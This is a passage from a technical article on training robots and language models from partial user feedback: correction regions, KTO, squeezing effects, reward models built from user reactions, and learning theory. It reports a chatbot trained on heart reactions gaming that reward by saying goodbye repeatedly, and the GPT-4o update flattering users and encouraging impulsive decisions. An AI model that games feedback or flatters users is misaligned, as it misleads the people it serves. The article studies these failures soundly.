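The second line inserts the definition of the target, and the third uses π∇log π = ∇π. The last line is the gradient of −log Σ w(a)π(a). The two gradients match exactly only on the first step after the target is computed, because later steps use a target computed from an older policy. If w is always 0 or 1, the two losses also have the same value, because the ratio of target to policy is 1/π(A) everywhere in the region A, which makes the divergence −log π(A).

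Because the target starts from the current policy, it keeps the policy's relative preferences among the actions in the region. Like the any-label loss, it therefore tends to favour actions that are already likely. Li and colleagues avoid a uniform starting point, which would spread probability over the whole ball, because some actions in the ball may be poor and training on them could make the policy worse.

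SDP applies the idea to *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. These policies can sample actions but give no convenient way to calculate an action's probability, so SDP draws samples from an approximate target and trains the network to reproduce them. To draw the samples, it runs the policy's noise-removal process and, after each step, replaces any action outside the ball with a+. If the policy rarely produces an action inside the ball by itself, most samples probably end up at or near a+, so training would begin close to imitation and move away from it as the robot improves.

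These policies also plan a *chunk* of several actions at once, often 16. SDP puts a separate ball around each action in the teacher's chunk and accepts a sampled chunk only if every action is inside its ball. When the researchers steered samples towards a+ and discarded the chunks that missed, the robot succeeded in 43% of attempts, against 99% with SDP's replacement rule. Replacing stray actions with random points in the ball, instead of with a+, still gave 98%. Discarding may have worked so badly because few chunks pass. If each of 16 actions had an independent 50% chance of being inside its ball, only one chunk in 65,536 would be accepted.

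### When the regions close in on a good action

A single ball usually contains poor actions as well as good ones, so further corrections have to narrow it down. CLIC's designers prove that its regions can converge on optimal actions, whether a state has one or several. The simplest case, where there is one best action and the teacher always shows it exactly, shows what such a result requires.

Suppose the robot starts 8 cm from the best movement and r is 0.5. The first ball has a radius of 4 cm, so once the policy has learned to stay inside it, the robot is at most 4 cm off. The next correction reduces this to 2 cm, and after n corrections the error is at most 8 × 0.5ⁿ cm. This requires three conditions:

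- every ball contains the best movement
- the policy learns to act inside each ball before the next correction
- r is below 1, and the teacher keeps correcting the errors that remain

If r is 1, the robot could stay on the edge of the ball, 8 cm away, without ever leaving the region.

The first condition becomes harder to meet as the robot improves. If the teacher's movements are up to 1 cm off, a ball is sure to contain the best movement only when r times the length of the correction is at least 1 cm. At r = 0.5 the correction must be at least 2 cm long, and at r = 0.1 at least 10 cm. Late corrections tend to be short, so their balls are small and more likely to miss the best movement. When a ball misses, training moves probability away from the best movement, as it would after a mistaken bad mark. Later corrections can't bring that movement back into the overlap of all the balls, although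 the policy may still end up near it if the teacher's errors are random and fall on different sides of it. SDP trains on all the corrections without computing this overlap, and relies on the network to combine those from similar states.

Acceptable actions can also lie far apart. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the teacher corrects a collision by steering left. A ball around the left-hand movement allows for unmarked good actions nearby, but w(a) is zero outside it, as in the naive approach, so the right-hand movement is excluded even if the teacher would have been just as happy with it. If the teacher steers right the next time, the two balls don't overlap, and their combined loss is lowest when the robot goes each way half the time. A diffusion policy can represent both routes, but a policy with a single bell curve may centre the curve between them, on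 the obstacle.

If actions outside the ball had a small positive w(a), they would no longer be excluded entirely, but corrections would be weaker when the policy rarely acts inside the ball.

### Accurate and noisy corrections

Li and colleagues compared SDP with CLIC and four other methods on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, fitting a square part onto a peg, picking up a can, and lifting an object with two arms. A simulated teacher took over when the robot went wrong. In half of the tests, the researchers added random noise to the teacher's actions.

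| Method | What training does with a correction | Success, accurate | Success, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDP | moves a diffusion policy into the balls | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| Diffusion policy | imitates the teacher's action | 87.8% | 71.1% |
| Ambient diffusion policy | imitates, with a model of the noise | 83.2% | 78.1% |
| CLIC | moves an energy-based policy into the ball | 77.2% | 60.6% |
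| Diffusion policy with DPO | imitates, and compares the two actions | 69.1% | 62.1% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | imitates, with an energy-based policy | 55.9% | 29.3% |

An *energy-based* policy computes a score for every possible action, much as a softmax policy scores each action in a list. CLIC and implicit behaviour cloning both use an energy-based policy and plan one action at a time, whereas the other four methods use diffusion and plan chunks of actions. A fair test of the ball therefore compares methods with the same kind of policy. With accurate corrections, SDP beat the plain diffusion policy by 4 percentage points, and CLIC beat implicit behaviour cloning by 21. With noisy corrections, the margins were 15 and 31 points.

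But CLIC itself did worse than the plain diffusion policy in both conditions, so its regions didn't make up for its weaker policy. Noise lowered the scores of both by about 17 points, and SDP's by only 5.

A designer can also handle noise by modelling it, as the ambient method does. The researchers gave this method an unfair advantage by using the optimal actions to work out how the noise distorted the teacher's actions, but it still did worse than SDP on average. The noise was random in all of these tests, so they don't show how any of the methods copes with a consistent bias, such as a teacher who always steers slightly too far left. A ball centred on one of that teacher's corrections would also be too far left.

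### Is imitation too strict and comparison too loose?

Li and colleagues argue that imitation is too strict, because it treats one action as the only target even though that action may be flawed. They also argue that a comparison provides too little constraint, since it ranks two actions and leaves almost all the others unconstrained.

The results support the first half of this argument fairly well. SDP and plain imitation use the same diffusion policy with different training losses, and the performance gap between them widened when the teacher's actions became less reliable. SDP also beat imitation on a standard set of demonstrations that contained no rejected actions. For each demonstrated action, the researchers invented a negative one, placed to give the ball a radius they had chosen in advance. These invented actions contained no information about the robot's mistakes, so at least some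 of SDP's advantage comes simply from softening the target.

The second half has weaker support. The comparison method in the table uses *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one. The researchers added this loss to ordinary imitation, which already constrains the policy, and success on the two-armed lifting task fell from 93% to 52%. A merely weak signal should have made little difference, so the comparison must have interfered with the imitation. One possible cause is that the robot's rejected action gets closer to the teacher's during training, so lowering the probability of the rejected action also lowers the teacher's. A cleaner test would train the same diffusion policy on half-spaces and on balls.

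When the corrections were noisy, the comparison-based DPO version also did better than plain imitation on the block-pushing task, 40% to 33%, and matched it on picking up the can.

Li and colleagues also tested SDP against imitation on a real robot arm that had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. After 50 demonstrations, neither method solved any of 40 hard starting positions, which needed at least five changes of contact with the block. On 40 medium positions, SDP solved 23 and imitation 18. A person then corrected the robot over 40 more episodes, and the researchers retrained both methods on all the data. After retraining, SDP solved 35 of the hard positions and 39 of the medium ones, compared with 23 and 35 for imitation.

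A gap this large on the hard cases is unlikely to arise by chance in 40 attempts. However, the person was correcting a robot trained with SDP, so the corrections addressed SDP's mistakes and not necessarily those of the imitation policy. The simulated tests avoid this problem because each method collected its own corrections.

### Steps that the teacher left alone

The teacher doesn't intervene during most of a robot's work, so a method for continuous actions needs a way to interpret the steps without interventions. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) treat them as unlabelled and use later versions of the policy to suggest better actions for them. Their method, *SeRA*, adds this to SDP.

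After 20 rounds of training, for example, SeRA takes the states that the robot visited in round 5 and computes the actions that the policies from rounds 6 to 20 would choose there. If at least ten later policies are available and their actions nearly agree, the newest policy's action becomes the centre of a ball. The radius is the distance from that action to the robot's original action, so r is 1 and the original action lies on the edge. The original action therefore remains acceptable, but it isn't the training target.

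SeRA also uses chunks in which the teacher supplied only some of the 16 actions, whereas SDP discards them. SeRA keeps the teacher's actions at the start of the chunk, fills in later ones from the newest policy until the policies disagree, and leaves the rest out of the loss.

The table gives average success over five simulated tasks. In the online tests, each method collected its own corrections, and in the offline tests, all methods used the same data.

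| Use of the steps without corrections | Online | Offline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (SDP) | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Imitate all of the robot's actions | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| Imitate its actions from successful attempts | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| Imitate the later policies' answers exactly | 79.2% | 54.8% |
| None, but keep partly corrected chunks | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| SeRA | 94.7% | 97.0% |

Counting silence as approval helped the Pac-Man agents of Cederborg and colleagues, but it did harm here. The simulated teacher stepped in only when the robot's action differed from its own by more than a threshold, so an uncorrected action could still be noticeably wrong, and imitating it exactly trained the robot to repeat the error. Even actions from successful attempts lowered the average.

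More than half of SeRA's gain over SDP came from keeping the partly corrected chunks, which doesn't require guessing what a user's silence means. The later policies' outputs added another two or three points, but only when SeRA handled them carefully. In the offline test on the square part, shrinking the balls almost to points cut success from 96.3% to 59.4%. Keeping the balls but accepting outputs on which the policies disagreed cut it to 31.4%. A ball allows for small errors in its centre, but it doesn't help if the centre is far from any good action.

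Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between policies doesn't prove they are right, since later policies can share a mistake. SeRA's way of setting the radius makes this worse when the newest answer is almost the same as the robot's original action, because the ball then shrinks almost to a point. An error that has persisted through every round of training gets the strictest target, although nobody has approved it.

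SeRA also controlled a real robot that had to pick two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl. With the same corrections and training time, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 for SDP and 12 for the version that only kept partly corrected chunks. The difference between 16 and 12 could easily be due to chance.

In that test, SeRA used very small balls around human corrections. It set r to 0.01 for them, down from 0.1 in simulation, so the ball around a 5 cm correction included only movements within half a millimetre of the teacher's. This treated the teacher's action as almost the only acceptable one. The wide balls were around the policies' own answers.

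## Good and bad marks on a language model's responses

For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt x, including the conversation so far, and the action is the whole response y. The possible responses are separate items, like the ten targets in Wargus, but there are far too many to list. The acceptable set is also very large, because a good answer usually stays good if the model swaps a word or reorders two sentences. The user sees one response and clicks thumbs-up, thumbs-down or nothing.

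A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If a response has 200 tokens and each has probability 0.8, the whole response has probability 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

### Why the expected any-label loss gives almost no signal

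Suppose the user gives this response an error-free good mark and δ is 0.5. E is then almost exactly 0.5, and the push on the response's score is

4 × 10⁻²⁰ × (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 4 × 10⁻²⁰

An error-free bad mark gives a push of −π(y|x), which is equally small and doesn't depend on δ. A larger step size doesn't solve the problem, because it scales the marks on short responses too. A 20-token response with the same probability per token has probability 0.01, so a mark on it would count about 10¹⁷ times as much as a mark on the 200-token response.

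A good mark has a noticeable effect only if δ is about as small as π(y|x). A δ that small is realistic for the set of all 200-token strings, since nearly all of them are gibberish, but not for the responses the model actually writes, of which perhaps eight in ten are acceptable. A single δ can't describe both. Setting δ near zero brings back the naive loss, −log π(y|x), which is the loss used in ordinary *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model learns to imitate example responses.

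### Unlikelihood training

One way round the tiny probabilities is to apply the loss to each token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, use −log(1 − p), the loss for an error-free bad mark, with p as the probability of a single token. For a whole response marked bad, it becomes

−Σₜ log(1 − π(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

When a token with probability p is marked bad, it gets a push of −p, which is −0.8 if p is 0.8. Every other possible next token gets a push of q × p/(1 − p), where q is its own probability, so the loss applies the same formula to all unmarked tokens.

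Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves, not to learn from users. When their standard model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They had the model continue a passage and penalised the tokens that belonged to a repeated sequence. This reduced repetition substantially in fewer than 1,500 updates.

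The model was also trained to predict the correct next token of ordinary text, which changes what happens to tokens that are neither correct nor penalised. If the two losses have equal weight, these other tokens gain only when the penalised token has a probability above 0.5. Below that, training on the correct token pushes them down more than the penalty pushes them up.

In the repetition task, an algorithm identifies the tokens at fault, but a thumbs-down marks the whole response. If a 200-token answer contains one wrong date, the loss penalises all 200 tokens. It pushes hardest on the tokens with the highest probability. A grammatical word with probability 0.99 gets a push of −0.99, while a wrong date with probability 0.1 gets −0.1.

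### KTO

The second way round is to measure how much a response's probability has changed, instead of how large it is. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare the policy with a fixed *reference model*, normally the model as it was before this stage of training:

r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

If training doubles a response's probability, r is 0.69, whether the response started at 0.1 or 4 × 10⁻²⁰. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), the losses are

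- λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a response marked good
- λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a response marked bad

The designer chooses β, often 0.1, and the weights λ_D and λ_U. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, which is the average of r over the policy's own responses. KTO estimates it cheaply by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, averaging their log-ratios and replacing a negative average with zero. (The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.)

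At the start of training, r and z₀ are zero, so a good mark moves the model's weights by β/4, or 0.025, times the gradient of log π(y|x). That factor was 4 × 10⁻²⁰ under the expected any-label loss at δ = 0.5.

KTO has no membership probability for unmarked responses. They affect the loss only through z₀, which training treats as a constant. An unmarked response starts with the probability that the reference model gave it. That probability changes during training because all the probabilities must add up to one and because responses share the model's weights, and no term in the loss keeps it from falling.

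The push fades as a response moves far from the reference point, which gives some protection against wrong marks. If the user gives a good mark to a response that training has made extremely unlikely, the mark has little effect in KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that correct but difficult examples can have little effect for the same reason. For long responses, the push fades late. At β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, the push from a good mark falls to 4% of its initial strength only once the response is about 10²⁰ times as likely as before. The 200-token response would be almost certain by then, leaving hardly any probability for other good answers.

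In their main test, Ethayarajh and colleagues turned pairs of responses into good and bad marks by counting the preferred response as good and the other as bad. They compared KTO with DPO, the comparison-based loss from the robot studies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
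| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both responses marked | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response marked per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with a push that never fades | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The fourth row is closest to what users provide, and KTO still beat DPO with half the data. On another data set, a language model judged KTO's responses better than the reference answers 63% of the time with one mark per prompt, compared with 60% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of about three and a half points, so the difference could be due to chance. Marks made from pairs also differ from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, because a "bad" response may have been only slightly worse than the other response in the pair.

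KTO can handle a shortage of good marks. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of them and gave each remaining one 13 times the weight of a bad mark, and KTO still matched or beat DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, also describes it as robust to such an imbalance.

The evidence on unlikelihood training is less direct. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite an earlier study that found it worse than *conditional fine-tuning*, which trains the model on responses labeled good or bad and then prompts it for a good one. In their own tests, conditional fine-tuning in turn did worse than DPO on the larger models.

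### Where the probability goes after a bad mark

If training lowered only the rejected response's score, the other responses would all gain in proportion to the probability they already had. A response at 20% would gain twice as much as one at 10%. But a gradient step also raises the other scores, by amounts that *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives for single tokens as

Δz(k) ∝ π(rejected) × π(k)

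The most likely alternative gets the largest increase in score, so its probability grows faster than the others'. If the rejected response is rare, the other alternatives can lose probability. The table shows one step of size 1 that lowers log π(A) for a model with four possible responses.

| Response | Before, A common | After | Before, A rare | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (marked bad) | 50% | 31.5% | 1% | 0.2% |
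| B | 35% | 51.6% | 69% | 79.3% |
| C | 10% | 11.5% | 20% | 14.1% |
| D | 5% | 5.5% | 10% | 6.4% |

When A is rare, its probability can fall by at most one percentage point, yet B's rises by ten. Most of that increase comes from C and D, which the user never marked. Researchers call this the *squeezing effect*. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the most likely alternative always gains probability, and that the other alternatives lose more when the rejected response was rarer.

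The effect of a bad mark depends on the loss. With −log(1 − π(A)), the step for a rare response A would change every score by 0.01 or less. DPO and KTO use the logarithm of the response's probability, so a mark still has an effect when that probability is tiny, but a bad mark on a rare response can also lower the probability of other unmarked responses.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces squeezing in a simple softmax classifier without language, so large neural networks aren't the cause. In language models, *MaPPO* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. But lowering the probability of bad responses may also have benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into a part that raises the probability of good responses and a part that lowers the probability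 of bad ones. The second part had no clear effect on the direction of learning on data like the training data, but it did have an effect on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

### Training on bad marks alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested training on bad marks alone. A model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and an automatic checker marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers then trained the model on only the right answers, only the wrong ones, or both. The table shows how often the model solved a test problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts was right.

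| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

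Training on bad marks alone did nearly as well as standard training when the model had one attempt, and it kept the model's answers varied over many attempts. Training on good marks alone reduced that variety, because raising the probability of one correct answer lowers the probability of other correct answers, as in the naive loss.

Zhu and colleagues derive the same formula as *Anchored Policy Optimization* but see it as an advantage because probability moves to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. *Anchored Policy Optimization* warns that the most likely path takes over, and *SPS* (2026) also attributes a loss of variety in reinforcement learning to squeezing. The two views may describe different cases. Zhu and colleagues penalised answers that the model had just written, which mostly contain likely tokens, so the "common" half of the table above applies more often.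 Standard reinforcement learning also uses good marks, which may account for part of the loss of variety.

In the simplified version of the loss, a penalised token with probability p gets a push of −p(1 − p), which is only about −0.01 when p is 0.99. This avoids the heavy penalty that unlikelihood training puts on ordinary grammar.

These conditions are much more favorable than those a user's marks would provide. The checker judged every answer. The untrained model could also already solve almost every MATH problem within 256 attempts, so probability taken from wrong answers could move to right ones. If a model's next most likely response has the same fault as the rejected one, a bad mark can replace one bad response with another.

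### Inferring satisfaction from the next message

Developers can also train a reward model on users' marks and use it to score new responses. This replaces the single δ with a separate estimate for every unmarked response. The policy then learns from responses it samples itself. Because it samples each response y with probability π(y|x), the update for a sampled response doesn't need to include that tiny factor.

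*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes its marks from the messages users write after a response. It uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous response.

For the full data set, the language model sorted follow-ups into explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because a similar message within two turns was positive. They discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 responses with grades y from 1 to 4.

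The reward model estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.6, which is the expected grade.

The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had mixed results against eight reward models trained mostly on preference pairs. It scored 69.7% on a hard test of resistance to superficial style, where the best competitor scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, it scored 86.0%, and seven of the eight competitors scored higher. Peng and colleagues also compared data sets of equal size and found that the one with ten times as many users consistently produced the better model.

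Users often reply angrily when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. A language model searched WildReward's data for such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the total. Without these corrections, the smaller WildReward model preferred the proper refusal in only 28.5% of test cases, against 90.4% with them. These few errors mattered because they all concerned one kind of response; random errors at the same rate would have had little effect. But the corrections also lowered the model's accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests that deserved an answer.

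Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts. The current policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and DPO trained it to make the highest-scoring response more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs. With four responses per prompt, all generated before training began, the average reached only 58.6. No users tried the trained model, so the study doesn't show whether people were more satisfied with it.

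### Training on heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested on users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Meta's chatbot lets people add a heart to a response, and about 0.1% of responses get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict hearts, labelling a response 1 if it had a heart and 0 otherwise. They chose the data so that 10% of the responses had hearts.

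The reward model's training treats a missing heart as a bad mark, which does not harm the ranking of responses if users give hearts completely at random among the responses they like. But hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. Responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model also sometimes penalised proper refusals, and filtering the data barely helped.

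Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
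| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 95% interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7% and is probably too narrow because it treats prompts from the same user as independent. Safety scores fell in both trained versions.

The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. That correlation doesn't show that getting users to give more hearts makes them return, and a model that earns hearts by ending conversations could make users less likely to return.

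### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company says this signal is often useful, but that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how it trains models, so the update was probably not the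 first use of such feedback.

If users sincerely prefer flattering answers, their clicks have a systematic bias that more clicks would not remove. OpenAI's tests had the same weakness. OpenAI had given the update to a small group of users, and its measures in such trials include thumbs and side-by-side preferences. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. In Wargus, by contrast, the test battles used a reward that didn't depend on the user's opinion.

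This account doesn't establish that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says that each change "may have played a part", and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without that reward and compare how often each version flatters users, but it reports no such comparison.

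## What can be learned when the full set is never shown

A developer learns from a thumbs-up that one response was acceptable, but not which others would have been. Learning theorists study how well an agent can learn from such feedback if it is always true. They describe the user's opinion as a *rule* that assigns a set of acceptable actions to every state, and assume the agent starts with a list of candidate rules. (Their papers call a rule a hypothesis or a reward function.) The agent only has to pick any one action from the user's set, as under the any-label objective.

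### Four kinds of feedback

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) and *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) together cover four kinds of feedback. For each kind, the table shows what the learner would receive if the agent attacked target 1 when only targets 2 and 3 were acceptable.

| Kind of feedback | What the learner receives | Closest thing a user does |
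| --- | --- | --- |
| Full set | targets 2 and 3 | marks every acceptable action good |
| One correct answer | target 2 | demonstrates an action |
| Yes or no | no | clicks thumbs-down |
| One correct answer, plus yes or no | no, and target 2 | marks the agent's choice bad and another action good |

The last row describes what Judah and colleagues expected from many of their users, but real users depart from it in several ways. Pour and colleagues fix the correct answer before the agent acts, whereas a user watching the recording chooses a replacement after seeing what the agent did, perhaps the most similar acceptable action. Their theory also assumes feedback in every round, while the Wargus users left most decisions unmarked. Finally, many users who reject the agent's choice name no alternative, so the learner knows only that the user rejected that choice.

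A bare "no" can be very weak feedback. If only one action in ten is acceptable, the agent can try nine different actions in the same state and be wrong every time. Pour and colleagues therefore leave this kind of feedback out of their comparison.

### Why maximum likelihood can fail

The most common way to learn from single correct answers is maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy under which the teacher's answers are most probable. With one correct answer per question, this amounts to minimising the naive loss, as in supervised fine-tuning. It works well if the teacher's policy is on a short list that the designer knows. With a list of P policies and m demonstrations by a perfect teacher, the error rate falls in proportion to (log P)/m.

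Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, think this is the wrong assumption. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation. It's easier to describe what makes a solution correct than to predict which one a particular student will write. They assume only that the rule for correctness is on a short list of candidates. Two small constructions show that maximum likelihood can fail under that assumption, even if the teacher never makes a mistake.

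In the first, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules. The first rule accepts only 0, and the second accepts both. The first rule is true, so the teacher always answers 0, which fits both rules. The designer considers every policy that always gives correct answers under at least one of the rules. A policy with the highest likelihood answers 0 on the training questions but may answer 1 on all others, because the second rule allows that and the likelihood depends only on the training questions. If there are 100 times as many equally common questions as demonstrations, a policy that answers 1 on all the others is right at most 1% of the time.

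Maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee this outcome, because a policy that answers 0 to every question has the same likelihood. A network that shares weights between questions would probably learn that policy instead.

In the second construction, only one policy maximizes likelihood, and it is usually wrong. There is a single question and two candidate rules, one accepting ten answers and the other eleven, with only one answer, y*, in common. The eleven-answer rule is true, and the teacher always gives y*. To keep the list of policies as short as the list of rules, the designer considers one policy per rule, which picks evenly among the answers that rule accepts. The ten-answer policy gives y* a probability of 1/10 and the other gives it 1/11, so maximum likelihood selects the ten-answer policy, which is right only 10% of the time. More data favors the wrong policy more strongly. After 100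 demonstrations, the teacher's answers are about 14,000 times as likely under the ten-answer policy as under the other.

Always answering y* would be right under both rules, and a softmax policy with a free score for each answer would learn to do it. The failure comes from assuming that the teacher picks evenly among correct answers.

A large δ does not help in either case, because the expected any-label loss also leaves out questions without marks and is still lower for the policy that gives y* the higher probability.

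Joshi and colleagues trace the problem to copying the teacher's choices, which can be much harder than answering correctly. For example, if every answer to every question is correct, an agent needs no demonstrations to answer correctly, but it can't learn from any number of demonstrations which answer an arbitrary teacher would give to a new question.

### A learner that keeps several rules in play

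The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose makes no attempt to model how the teacher chooses. It gives each candidate rule a weight of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Take the next question.
2. Add up, for each possible answer, the weights of the rules that accept it, and give the answer with the largest total.
3. Receive one correct answer from the teacher, with no verdict on the learner's own.
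4. Set the weight of every rule that rejects the teacher's answer to zero. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the teacher's answer but rejects the learner's. Leave the remaining weights as they are.

Suppose there are four candidate rules for the battle, and D is the user's.

| Rule | Acceptable targets | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
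| C | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 |

Target 1 has a total weight of 3 and target 2 has 2, so the learner attacks target 1. The user then shows target 2, so the learner eliminates rules A and B and doubles the weight of D. The learner can't tell that attacking target 1 was a mistake, because C is still possible. If the user had also marked target 1 bad, the learner could have eliminated C as well.

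This works because the total weight never grows. The learner picked target 1 over the teacher's target 2 because the rules accepting target 1 weighed at least as much as those accepting target 2. Rules that accept both count equally on each side, so the rules that accept only target 1 weigh at least as much as those that accept only target 2. Step 4 removes all of the first group's weight and adds an amount equal to the second group's, so it removes at least as much as it adds.

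The true rule accepts every answer the teacher gives, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M. This can't exceed the total, which started at |R|, the number of candidate rules. Therefore

M ≤ log₂|R|

With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs and however many answers each question has. Without the doubling, a learner that takes an unweighted vote among the rules that still fit can make almost half a million mistakes with a list of that size.

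To turn this into a fixed agent, the designer runs the learner once through m demonstrations and keeps the policy it had at each step. For every new question, the agent picks one of these m policies at random. (This version halves and multiplies by 1.5 where the first one deletes and doubles.) If the demonstrations are all correct, then with probability at least 1 − p the agent's error rate is at most

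(16 log₂|R| + 12 log₂(2/p)) / m

For a million rules and p = 0.05, about 7,700 demonstrations guarantee an error rate of 5%. Increasing the number of rules to a trillion raises this to about 14,000, less than double. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible answers or the number of correct ones. That matters for language models, where both are enormous.

But the learner has to store a weight for every rule. The Wargus policy has 27 features, and if each rule scored actions with one 32-bit number per feature, there would be 2⁸⁶⁴ rules, or about 10²⁶⁰. Joshi and colleagues hope that someone will find a practical approximation, and leave open whether it would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

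### When no rule fits exactly

The bound on M holds only if one candidate rule is exactly right. Pour and colleagues also study the case where none is. They let the acceptable set change arbitrarily from round to round and measure the *regret*, which is the learner's number of mistakes minus the best rule's. A rule makes a mistake in any round where its set differs from the true one, even by a single action, while the learner avoids a mistake by naming any acceptable action.

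The key example has one state, three actions and three rules, which accept {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. If one of the rules is always right, a learner that sees one correct action per round makes at most one mistake.

Now suppose that the user shows each of three actions a third of the time, at random. When the user shows action 1, only action 1 is acceptable. When the user shows action 2 or 3, both of those are acceptable. Action 1 is then acceptable in a third of the rounds, and actions 2 and 3 are each acceptable in two-thirds. The learner should avoid action 1, but it can't find this out, because the demonstrations would look the same if action 1 had swapped roles with action 2 or 3.

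Every learner takes at least one of the three actions in a third of the rounds or more. If that action happens to be the odd one out, the learner is wrong in at least

1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9

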